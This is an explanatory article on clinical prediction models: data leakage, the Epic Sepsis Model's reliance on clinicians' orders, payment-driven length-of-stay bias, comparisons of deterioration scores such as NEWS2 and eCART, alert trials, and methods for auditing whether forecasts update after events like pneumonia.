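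Leakage often shows up as an implausibly important input. Albu and colleagues suggest that if a history of bloodstream infection is the best predictor of a bloodstream infection, the current infection may have been counted as part of the history. Leakage may barely change the AUROC, but the AUPRC, which summarizes how many of a model's alarms are correct across different thresholds, is more sensitive. In *LeakBench*'s simulated hospitals, one model's AUPRC was 0.45 with the leaking inputs and 0.27 without them.

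Bao and colleagues had a program trace every input to its source and reject any that became available too late or had no documented origin. Screening inputs by name doesn't work, because a leaking input's name may not reveal the leak.

### Measurements taken because staff are worried

Staff order tests when something looks wrong, so the order is evidence even before the result comes back, as with the lactate test in the ARES example.

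This evidence is real, but it depends on local habits. Suppose a nursing facility checks oxygen at night only in the 10% of patients who look unwell. Of these, 20% go to the hospital within two days, compared with 2% of the others. If the facility then starts checking everyone, a model that relies on the presence of a night reading will give every patient a 20% risk, even though the average risk is 3.8%.

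Notes have a similar problem. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) warns that progress notes can mention discharge plans well before the formal discharge, and that filtering notes by time won't remove these mentions. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) makes the same point about decisions that staff expect but haven't yet carried out. Both papers treat this as leakage, but whether it does any harm depends on what the prediction is for. A note on day 9 that the patient's daughter will collect her on Friday is excellent evidence for someone planning beds, but useless to the doctor who wrote it.

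A developer can tell whether a model relies on staff concern by checking whether its forecasts change when someone orders a test, before the result arrives. If the model is meant to warn staff of something they haven't noticed, the developer should leave out inputs that record staff actions, or at least evaluate the model on forecasts made before staff acted.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known test of this kind concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs fast treatment. Epic released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model recomputed a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect an infection.

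*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. It measured accuracy using each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off times. The strictest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, if that came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

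| Scores counted | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before clinicians' first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) explains that such data can make a model very accurate but still enter the record too late to speed up treatment. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson replied that organizations with different workflows had published evidence that patients benefited. Dutta and colleagues describe one such study, in which the odds of dying in the hospital from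 sepsis fell by 44% after alerts began. They consider the study prone to bias, partly because greater awareness of sepsis may have added milder cases.

Clinicians' orders don't explain the whole drop to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that ignored orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, probably because any model has less information early in a stay. Using each patient's highest score may also have exaggerated the contrast. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had far more chances to reach a high score. In the top row, patients with sepsis had more chances, because they stayed for a median of 268 hours.

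In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using it and more than 100 still used the original, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The study followed the new version through 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when the study counted only scores from before clinicians acted. This is much better than the original, but false alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

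Those figures leave out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic considers scores that early unreliable without one. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where 30% were excluded, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases. Hardly any software could give useful warning of sepsis that begins so soon, but hospitals should know that the figures exclude these patients.

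Dutta and colleagues ran the second version with its scores hidden from clinicians for 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system. They report no significant loss of accuracy when they left out scores from after clinicians acted. This is only limited reassurance. Under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model, they dated sepsis from the first culture or antibiotics, so leaving out scores from after those actions could change very little. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of that fall may reflect a different mix of patients, since the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, as it tends to when the outcome is more common in the group.

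Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local training on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. When they checked each hour's forecast against the next eight hours, it was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. The hourly test is closer to what a nurse faces, because nobody knows during a stay which score will be the highest. Local training may help, since Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual forecasts over 12 hours.

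Even a correct warning may come later than clinicians would want to start treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. At two of Wong and colleagues' four sites, the model's median warning came 1.9 and 4.2 hours before onset.

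### Treatment that hides danger

Past patients who got worse usually received treatment, and their records show what happened afterward. Suppose 40% of nursing-facility patients who start breathing fast would die without treatment, and 10% would die with it. If staff treat 90% of them, and treat them regardless of how ill they otherwise are, the death rate in the records is

risk under usual care = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀ = 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%

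where p is the share treated, r₁ is the risk with treatment and r₀ is the risk without it. If 12% of other patients die, a model trained on these records will treat fast breathing as almost harmless. That is correct as a forecast of what will happen if staff keep responding as they do now. It would be disastrous as a reason not to respond, because the risk without treatment is 40%. The forecast also goes wrong if care changes: on a short-staffed night when only half of these patients get treatment, the risk is 25%.

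If the model gives little or no weight to a sign that clinicians fear, the developer should check for this problem. The developer then has to decide which risk the user needs. Someone planning beds needs the risk under usual care, while someone deciding whether to treat a patient needs to compare the risk with and without treatment. Ordinary records may not be enough to estimate the risk without treatment. Adding treatment as an input won't solve this if staff treat the sickest patients first, and if they treat everyone, the records contain no untreated patients to learn from. Evidence from randomized trials can help. Without it, the safest course is to show the warning sign next to the forecast and never cancel a treatment because of a low score.

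If an alert leads to antibiotics that prevent sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records. Alerts can also make a model look better than it is, because they may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the sepsis definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, although sepsis rates at their sites did not change noticeably after the new version arrived.

### Stays that ended when payment ended

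Length of stay has a similar problem, because a patient may leave because payment has stopped rather than because they have recovered. A model trained on past stays learns from both kinds of discharge and can't distinguish them by date alone. This matters most when an insurer uses the forecast to decide when to stop paying, as patients allege in the dispute over nH Predict.

Suppose half of a group of patients need 10 days of care and half need 24, and a model forecasts the average, 17 days, for all of them. An insurer stops paying on day 17, and everyone still there goes home. The recorded stays are now 10 and 17 days, with an average of 13.5. If the insurer retrains the model on these stays and stops paying at the new average, the next average is 11.75 days. The forecasts get shorter each time although patients recover no faster. Patients who catch pneumonia are likely to have their stays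 cut short, so the retrained model will also underestimate how many days pneumonia adds.

Warning signs include a spike in discharges on the day a payment rule takes effect, and stays that differ in length between similar patients with different insurers. A cluster of hospital readmissions soon after coverage ends would be even more worrying. To correct the problem, facilities can record why each stay ended and the day the patient was well enough to leave, and developers can forecast that day instead of the day of discharge.

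Censoring the stays that payment cut short works only if the patients who lost coverage would otherwise have stayed as long as similar patients who kept it. If insurers tend to stop paying for people who are nearly ready to leave, the model will forecast stays that are too long. A discharge planner who only needs to know when a bed will be free can use a model trained on stays as they actually ended, as long as someone retrains it when the payment rules change.

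## How hospital deterioration scores update

A deterioration score is a forecast that hospital staff or software recalculate many times a day, as a single number, from a patient's measurements to warn of death, a move to intensive care or cardiac arrest. The simplest scores use only the latest measurements. Unlike a 17-day forecast that stays at 17 days, they respond to a pneumonia at once, but they don't take into account anything that came before it.

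### A worked example with NEWS2

Most British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, and NEWS2 is its second version. A nurse takes six measurements, looks up the points for each one in a chart, and adds 2 points if the patient is on supplemental oxygen. The total can be anything from 0 to 20. Applying the chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) to a patient who falls ill during the day gives these points:

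| Measurement | 08:00 | Points | 14:00 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 16 | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 97% | 0 | 93% | 2 |
| Supplemental oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 128 | 0 | 112 | 0 |
| Pulse | 78 | 0 | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 37.0 | 0 | 38.4 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **0** | | **6** |

The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires an urgent assessment and new measurements at least every hour for a total score of 5 or more. At 7, the patient needs continuous monitoring and an emergency team. At 0, one set of measurements every 12 hours is enough. The nurse who recorded a 0 at 08:00 could have waited until 20:00 to measure again under these rules, and the chart would have shown a 0 all afternoon.

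The 14:00 calculation doesn't use the 08:00 measurements. A patient who scored 10 yesterday and is recovering gets the same score of 6 as one who was well this morning, if their current measurements match. The blood pressure of 112 adds no points, even if it was 165 at breakfast. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) tells staff to follow the trend on the patient's chart, so they have to account for earlier measurements themselves.

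Small changes in the measurements can also raise the score a lot. A patient with 20 breaths a minute, 96% saturation, a systolic pressure of 111, a pulse of 90 and a temperature of 38.0 scores 0. If each measurement gets worse by the smallest step on the chart, the score rises to 6.

NEWS2 makes only two allowances for what is normal for a particular patient. People whose lung disease makes high oxygen levels dangerous can be scored on a separate scale, on which an oxygen saturation of 90% scores 0 instead of 3, and confusion adds points only if it is new. The Royal College notes that some healthy people have a systolic pressure below 100, but they still get at least 2 points at every check. Age and other illnesses add no points, because the working group thought that other illnesses would show up in the measurements and that extra points for age would be arbitrary.

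NEWS2 measures the evidence in Bayes' rule but leaves out the prior. A 25-year-old and an 85-year-old with heart failure can both score 6, and the clinician has to judge how much more worrying that is for the older patient.

### Scores that use past measurements

Three American scores take more of their data from the electronic record. eCART began at the University of Chicago, and its current version, eCARTv5, uses machine learning. Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with Epic's health-record software. The Rothman Index, also commercial, gives lower scores to patients in greater danger.

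| Score | Inputs | Use of the past | When it recomputes | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 | Six measurements and oxygen use | None | When staff take new measurements | Nothing |
| eCARTv5 | 97, including laboratory results and nurses' assessments | 24-hour highs and lows, and other trends | Whenever a new observation arrives | Input list is public, but the model is hard to interpret |
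| Epic index | 31 clinical measures | No 24-hour extremes of breathing rate or blood pressure | Every 15 minutes | Weights and training details |
| Rothman Index | Clinical data, without supplemental oxygen | No 24-hour extremes of breathing rate or blood pressure | Less often than the Epic index in one large comparison | Full accuracy figures at each alert threshold, before 2024 |

The Epic index would produce 24 scores between 08:00 and 14:00, but without new measurements they would rest on much the same evidence. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* lists the index's inputs but could not give detailed demographics for the patients in the training data. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reported that Epic had not made the model's structure, parameters or training procedure public, so a hospital can't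 look up how much a new fever should move the score, although it can test this by changing one input.

*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes how eCART was trained on 901,491 admissions, divided into eight-hour blocks as in a discrete-time hazard model. Two of its four most important inputs are the patient's highest breathing rate and lowest systolic pressure in the previous 24 hours. If the patient in the example is back to normal by 20:00, NEWS2 returns to 0, but eCART still uses the 24 breaths a minute as an input until the next afternoon. Keeping the earlier reading is useful if the improvement is temporary, but it may keep the score too high for a while if the patient has really recovered.

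When a measurement is missing, eCART reuses the latest one. But blood-gas and lactate results expire after 24 hours, because clinicians tend to order those tests only for patients who are getting worse.

Trends should improve accuracy. A patient with atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, may have a fast but stable pulse for years, and a model with access to earlier readings can distinguish that from a pulse that rose this morning. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, cite their group's earlier work as showing that trends improve accuracy, and say that trends probably reduce false alarms in patients like this.

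The contribution of trends to eCARTv5 is less clear. Its AUROC was 0.834 on past records, compared with 0.775 for eCARTv2, an older version. But besides adding trends, the developers also replaced logistic regression with a more flexible method and used more recent data. The high ranking of the 24-hour inputs doesn't show how much they improved the model, because without them it might have got much of the same information from the current breathing rate and blood pressure. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same patients with and without the trends.

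### Comparing the scores on the same patients

Edelson and colleagues compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system between 2019 and 2023. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. The AUROC measures how well each score predicted either event within the next 24 hours, using one randomly chosen score per stay. For the other columns, the team set each score's high-risk threshold so that it raised false alarms about as often as the original NEWS does at a threshold of 7. MEWS, the Modified Early Warning Score, is an older bedside score.

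| Score | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Deteriorating patients flagged | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 23.3% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 15.8% | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 19.1% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 16.6% | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Epic index | 0.808 | 14.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 16.9% | 64.9% | 5 hours |

The original NEWS, which a nurse can work out on paper, did better than the Epic index on every measure here. Frequent recomputation and more inputs evidently do not guarantee a better forecast.

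Edelson and colleagues recorded a warning time of zero hours for every deterioration that a score missed. The Rothman Index missed more than half of them, so its median warning time was zero. The Epic index missed 46%, so its median of 1 hour falls among the very shortest warnings it gave. That median mostly reflects missed patients, and doesn't mean that a nurse who receives an Epic alert usually has only an hour to act.

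Very long warnings are suspect because the alert may precede the illness that causes the deterioration. At the lower threshold of 5, NEWS had a median warning time of 31 hours, and for a quarter of deteriorations it first reached 5 at least 110 hours beforehand. If a patient triggers an alert on Monday and catches pneumonia on Thursday, the alert counts as a success, although Monday's score could not have included any evidence of the pneumonia.

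The comparison also has a conflict of interest, since Edelson and Churpek helped develop eCART, and the paper's affiliations include AgileMD, the company that obtained regulatory clearance for it. The Epic and Rothman scores ran live and were visible to clinicians, while the team calculated the others afterward. Epic and Rothman warnings that helped clinicians prevent deterioration may therefore have counted as false alarms. The results were consistent between hospitals that sent mobile alerts to their response nurses and those that didn't, which makes this bias a less likely explanation for the gap.

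Other studies found about the same accuracy for the Epic index. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies and found an AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own tests. About two thirds of the patients came from the Yale comparison, and individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. The index's ranking against NEWS is less settled. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that the Epic index appeared to outperform NEWS in studies at Michigan and Vanderbilt. The Vanderbilt study counted calls to the rapid response team, the critical-care staff who attend deteriorating patients. This may have favored the Epic index if clinicians saw its score before deciding to call.

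Churpek and colleagues tested eCARTv5 at 21 hospitals that had not supplied its training data. In 1,769,461 past admissions its AUROC was 0.834, compared with 0.766 for NEWS. In 205,946 later admissions, with the software running live, it was 0.828, compared with 0.767 for NEWS. These figures are well below the 0.895 at Yale, probably in part because they include every score during a stay instead of one chosen at random. The median warning time at the high-risk threshold was also shorter, at 5 hours in the past admissions. In the live test, patients with high scores deteriorated more often than the model predicted.

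The team also recalculated the live scores from stored records for 162,335 of the later admissions. The AUROC was 0.825 for the recalculated scores and 0.817 for the live ones. Staff had since corrected some values and backdated some vital signs, so the stored records again made the model look slightly better than it was at the bedside.

### Why most alerts are false

Even the best score in the Yale comparison was wrong in more than three quarters of its high-risk alerts. The main reason is that deterioration within any given 24 hours is rare. The share of alerts that are correct depends on the base rate p as well as on the score:

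share correct = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Sensitivity is the share of scores before a deterioration that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of other scores that don't. The published Yale figures imply that p was about 1.1%, so of every 10,000 scores, about 111 came in the 24 hours before a deterioration and 9,889 did not. At the lower, moderate-risk thresholds, the counts are roughly:

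| | NEWS of 5 or more | eCART of 94 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 57 | 58 |
| False alerts | 544 | 277 |
| Share correct | 9.5% | 17.3% |

eCART halves the number of false alerts while catching just as many deteriorations, which is a large improvement. Yet five in six of its alerts are still false. For half of them to be correct at this base rate and sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise from 97.2% to about 99.4%.

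A NEWS of 5 or more is fairly strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 9.4 (51.5% divided by 5.5%), but it raises a 1.1% risk to only 9.5%.

The measured burden changes when hospitals count patients instead of scores. NEWS reached 5 at least once in 115,301 of the Yale stays, nearly a third of the total, and 14,055 (12%) of those patients deteriorated.

Checking a patient can be worthwhile even if the alert turns out to be false. A patient with a one-in-ten chance of dying or going to intensive care within a day should be properly assessed by a clinician, but usually doesn't need an immediate transfer. However, staff who repeatedly find nothing wrong may stop responding. It is also unclear how many of the correct alerts gave clinicians new information, and the same doubt applies to the original Epic Sepsis Model.

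### What happened when staff acted on the scores

An accurate alert helps a patient only if it changes what staff do. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of these tools, describes a 2013 randomized trial with 19,116 patients at one American hospital. The alerts were highly specific for intensive care and death. The software sent some patients' alerts to the nurse manager in real time, but those patients were no less likely to die or go to intensive care than patients whose alerts were not sent.

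At Stanford, when a patient's Epic index reached 65, the nurse and physician each received an alert asking them to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated this process with a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above and just below a cutoff. A patient whose score peaked at 66 was probably about as ill as one whose score peaked at 64, but only the first triggered an alert.

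About 950 of the 9,938 patients had peak scores within 7 points of the cutoff of 65. At the cutoff, the alert and meeting reduced the combined rate of rapid-response calls, intensive-care transfers and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval was wide (0.8 to 20.1), and it included zero when the analysis included patients more than 9 points from the cutoff. The alert and meeting had no clear effect on deaths. Before the program began, the combined rate did not jump significantly at 65, so the score alone doesn't explain the difference.

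Some of that reduction may have occurred because nurses and physicians already at the bedside for the alert had less need to call a response team, rather than because fewer patients got worse.

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, runs Advance Alert Monitor, a program that uses a model to predict unplanned transfers to intensive care. According to Edelson and colleagues, a study at several of its hospitals linked the program to lower mortality among high-risk patients but did not show that care had improved. A similar study of an earlier version of eCART also found lower mortality, along with earlier and more frequent transfers to intensive care and more frequent checks of vital signs. These changes in care make it more plausible that the eCART program itself helped, because they suggest how its alerts could have benefited patients. Neither study randomized patients, so other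 changes at the hospitals could account for some of the benefit.

CHARTWatch, at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, recomputes each general-medicine patient's risk every hour. *From compute to care* describes how the system sends high-risk alerts to the phones of physicians and charge nurses, updates the list that physicians use to organize their teams, and emails the nurses twice a day. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) evaluated CHARTWatch in a nonrandomized controlled study. They compared general-medicine patients before and after the system began, with patients in other medical units without alerts as a further comparison. The study covered 13,649 general-medicine admissions and 8,470 in the other units, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*.

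Global News (2024) reported that deaths among patients not receiving palliative care were 26% lower with CHARTWatch. The comparison units help rule out changes that affected the whole hospital, but not changes specific to general medicine. The program also included a new care pathway for high-risk patients, which might have saved lives even with a simpler score.

The strongest evidence of fewer deaths comes from CONCERN, which calculates a patient's risk every hour from the way nurses document care. Nurses tend to check on a patient more often, and at unusual times, when they are worried. CONCERN is meant to make those worries visible to the rest of the team, so it can be useful even if it adds no information that the nurse lacks.

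The CONCERN trial randomized 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. According to NEJM Journal Watch, in-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units using CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports a reduction of over 35% in the risk of death. The raw rates imply 42%, so the lower figure is presumably adjusted for differences between the groups. Hospital stays were also more than half a day shorter in the units using CONCERN.

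Patients in the CONCERN units were about 25% more likely to go to intensive care. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed unanticipated transfers among the outcomes the trial was meant to reduce. The increase was good if staff moved patients sooner and saved them as a result. But the Stanford study counted every such transfer as a failure, and eCART's developers treat transfers as the deterioration they want to predict. A fall in transfers is therefore hard to interpret without the number of deaths.

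*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a study from January 2026, followed 35,627 ward admissions, of which 2,906 triggered an alert. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of these patients within 24 hours, and 1.06% of them had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest (about 15 arrests against 31). The comparison has a serious flaw, because the groups depended on whether staff responded. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, would count in the group without a response. This is immortal time bias, and with so few arrests, a handful of such cases could account for much of the difference. Staff may also have chosen to respond to patients they thought they could help.

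A stronger test of AI cardiac-arrest alerts is planned. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is the protocol for a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups of patients switch from usual care to the alerts in a random order. Some of its authors work for VUNO, which sells the software.

### Separating the score from the response

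These studies compare a package of score, alert and response with ordinary care, so none of them shows how much of the benefit came from the score's accuracy. Gallo and colleagues say this explicitly about Stanford, where patients on both sides of the cutoff were scored in the same way and differed only in whether the score set off the alert and meeting.

A rough calculation shows why both the score and the response to it matter. Suppose a response team prevents one in five of the deteriorations it is warned about. In the Yale high-risk figures, eCART flags 76% of deteriorating patients, so the team would prevent 15% of all deteriorations. With the Epic index, which flags 54%, it would prevent 11%. But if better staffing or a clearer protocol let the team prevent two in five, it would prevent 22% with the Epic index, more than with eCART and the weaker response. This assumes that warnings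 from both scores arrive in time and that staff take them equally seriously.

A hospital could measure the score's own contribution by keeping the same response team and protocol on every ward and randomizing which score triggers them. Wards could use NEWS2 or eCART, for example, with thresholds set so that the team gets the same number of calls from each score. Any difference in deaths would then come from which patients the scores flagged and how early. The hospital could measure the effect of the response by using one score everywhere and randomizing what staff do when it rises.

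## Testing updating against records of past cases

A nursing facility can use past records to check whether its forecasts respond to pneumonia, without running a trial. For each past stay, an analyst can compare what the software forecast on the morning of day 9 with what happened to the patient. This takes little effort, but the analyst has to score the patients with pneumonia separately, because an overall score can hide a failure to update.

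### Replaying past stays

The test has four steps:

1. Choose the landmark times and the outcome. Landmarks should fall when someone makes a decision, such as the morning of a coverage review, and the outcome needs a fixed deadline, such as "still here after day 20." Gao and colleagues cite a review of 16 models of catheter infections in which 15 had no deadline and simply forecast an infection at any time during the stay.
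2. Freeze the record at each landmark, keeping only what had entered it by then. If the software saved its live forecasts, use those. If not, rerun it on the frozen record, with a model that never trained on these patients.
3. Score the forecasts for everyone still in the facility.
4. Score them again, separately for patients who had caught pneumonia by the landmark and those who had not. A patient who caught it on day 14 belongs in the second group on day 9, because nobody could have known about it yet.

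With fixed landmarks, the day-9 pneumonia group mixes patients who fell ill that morning with others who fell ill on day 2. Sun, Chiou and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Risk Prediction Triggered by Intermediate Events Using Survival Tree Ensembles*, built a model whose landmarks can depend on when each patient has a particular clinical event. An audit can also use the pneumonia as its landmark and compare forecasts from the morning before it, the morning after it and three days later, all for the same deadline. If the forecasts are far too low the morning after the pneumonia but right by the third day, the evidence is arriving late. If they are still too low a week later, the software either never receives the evidence or gives it too little weight. Patients who have gone home should stay in the calculation with a forecast of 0%, so that the group is the same each day.

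### Why one overall score hides the failure

A quarter of the facility's 1,000 past patients stayed past day 20, so a forecast of 25% for every patient is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is 25 points too low for the 9% of patients with pneumonia.

| Patients present on day 9 | Number | Stayed past day 20 | Static forecast | Brier score, static | Brier score, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
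| All | 1,000 | 25% | 25% | 0.1875 | 0.1813 |
| With pneumonia | 90 | 50% | 25% | 0.3125 | 0.2500 |
| Without pneumonia | 910 | 22.5% | 25% | 0.1751 | 0.1745 |

Correct updating improves the overall Brier score by only 3%, and the AUROC rises from 0.50 to just 0.56. Someone who saw only those figures could reasonably decide that the update wasn't worth the trouble. The improvement is small because it equals the average squared revision:

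0.09 × 0.25² + 0.91 × 0.025² = 0.0062

The 25-point error adds little to the average squared error because squaring makes it smaller and only 9% of patients had pneumonia. If 1% had it, the same error would add about 0.0006, which is too little to notice.

The direct test is to calculate the average error among patients who had the event:

average error = sum of (outcome − forecast) / number of patients with the event

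The outcome is 1 for a long stay and 0 for a shorter one, so the answer should be close to zero. Here it is 0.25, nearly five standard errors from zero. The improvement in the overall Brier score comes from the same patients and the same mistake, but it is only about two and a half standard errors from zero.

The observed-to-expected ratio also shows the failure. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) defines it as the number of events that occurred divided by the number predicted. The ratio is 1.0 for the facility as a whole and 2.0 for the pneumonia group.

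*Determinants of Prolonged Postoperative Length of Stay After Carotid Revascularization* reports on 318 patients in Kazakhstan who had a narrowed neck artery reopened. Of the 10 who had a complication, 7 (70%) had a prolonged stay, compared with 21% of the others. Yet adding complications to the model raised its AUROC only from 0.629 to 0.663. That small rise is little guide to how much a complication should change one patient's forecast. The 70% is also very uncertain because it comes from only 10 patients, and some complications may have resulted from a long stay rather than caused it.

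Forecasts measured in days can hide errors in the same way. *Single-Center External Validation and Calibration of the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* compared predicted and actual hospital stays after emergency surgery for colorectal cancer. The median error was 0 days, but patients stayed 2.5 days longer than predicted on average, and the typical forecast was off by about 5.5 days in either direction.

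Splitting patients by event can also miss failures to update. A 50% forecast for all 90 pneumonia patients passes the test, although 30 of the 50 with low oxygen stayed past day 20 and only 15 of the other 40 did. The analyst could keep splitting, but the groups soon become tiny, and testing 20 kinds of event at the usual 5% level produces about one false alarm on average. It is better to write down the few most important events before looking at the results.

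### Accuracy at each point in the stay

*From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) recommends reporting accuracy at each decision time instead of one pooled AUROC. The time-dependent versions of the two scores are

AUROC(t, w) = Pr(pᵢ > pⱼ | i has the outcome by t + w and j does not)

BS(t, w) = average of (yᵢ − pᵢ)²

where t is the landmark, w is how far ahead the forecast looks, p is the forecast probability and y is the outcome. Both scores include only patients who are still at risk at time t. *Software Application Profile* describes dynamicLM, a program that calculates both and draws a calibration plot for each landmark.

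The Brier score and the AUROC can disagree. Parast, Mathews and Friedberg (2019), in *Dynamic risk prediction for diabetes using biomarker change measurements*, forecast whether people at high risk of type 2 diabetes would develop it in the next two years. Their static model used each person's latest blood results, but its weights were estimated at the start of the study and it ignored the years the person had already gone without diabetes. At year 3, in the placebo group, its Brier score was 0.167, compared with 0.099 for a landmark model, but the AUROCs did not differ significantly. The static model put people in about the right order, but its probabilities were wrong, and much of the error probably came from ignoring the elapsed time. Parast and colleagues point out that a simple formula would have corrected for this, but that people who use static models don't normally apply it.

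*Landmarking with Latent Class Mixed Models for Dynamic Prediction of Time-to-event Data* (2026) compared several models on data from AIDS patients. The AUROCs differed substantially between methods, but all the landmark models had similar Brier scores.

Some patients' records stop before the outcome, for example because a study ended. Leaving those patients out can bias the Brier score, so analysts give extra weight to similar patients whose outcomes they know. A patient with a known outcome who had a 75% chance of remaining under observation counts as 1/0.75, or about 1.33, patients. A facility that records every stay to its end can skip this step.

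### How many patients the test needs

The chance of detecting an error depends far more on the number of patients with the event than on the total number of patients. If the true figure is 50% and the forecast is 25%, about 26 pneumonia patients give an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level. If 9% of patients have pneumonia, that requires replaying about 290 stays. Detecting a smaller error, such as a forecast of 40% when the true figure is 50%, requires about 190 pneumonia patients, or about 2,100 stays. A small facility can pool records across several years or with other facilities, as long as discharge practices are similar.

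A result based on too few cases can look reassuring. If 5 of 10 pneumonia patients stay past day 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 24% to 76%, so the test can't rule out the static forecast of 25%.

Repeated forecasts for the same patient add much less information than they seem to. Scoring 90 pneumonia patients on five mornings gives 450 rows of data, but each patient has only one outcome, staying past day 20 or not, so the five errors are nearly the same. Treating the rows as independent would make the confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be. The usual remedy is a bootstrap that draws patients at random, with replacement, and includes all of each patient's rows. The analyst recalculates the score for each of several hundred such samples and measures how much it varies. If many of the patients caught pneumonia in the same outbreak, the patients aren't independent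 either, and the analyst should draw whole outbreaks instead.

Pooling all the mornings also gives more influence to patients with long stays, because they contribute more rows. At late landmarks, few cases remain. Only 872 of the 30,862 periods of catheter use in Gao and colleagues' data lasted past day 30.

### Does one revision predict the next?

Economists have developed tests of whether the direction of a forecast's next revision can be predicted. It shouldn't be predictable, because if you can tell today that tomorrow's forecast will be higher, today's forecast should already be higher.

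Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested this by checking whether revisions are correlated with earlier ones. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, write the test as a regression, which in simplified notation is

rₜ = a + λ·rₜ₋₁ + error

where rₜ is the latest revision and rₜ₋₁ is the one before it. An efficient forecast has a λ of 0. Suppose pneumonia should move a forecast from 25% to 50% at once, but the software closes half of the remaining gap each day. The forecast goes to 37.5%, then 43.8%, then 46.9%. Each revision is half the size of the last, so λ is 0.5.

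Nordhaus found positive correlations between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. Dovern and colleagues studied average forecasts of economic growth made shortly before the end of the year. When the average forecast rose by one point, it tended to rise by about another 0.4 points later.

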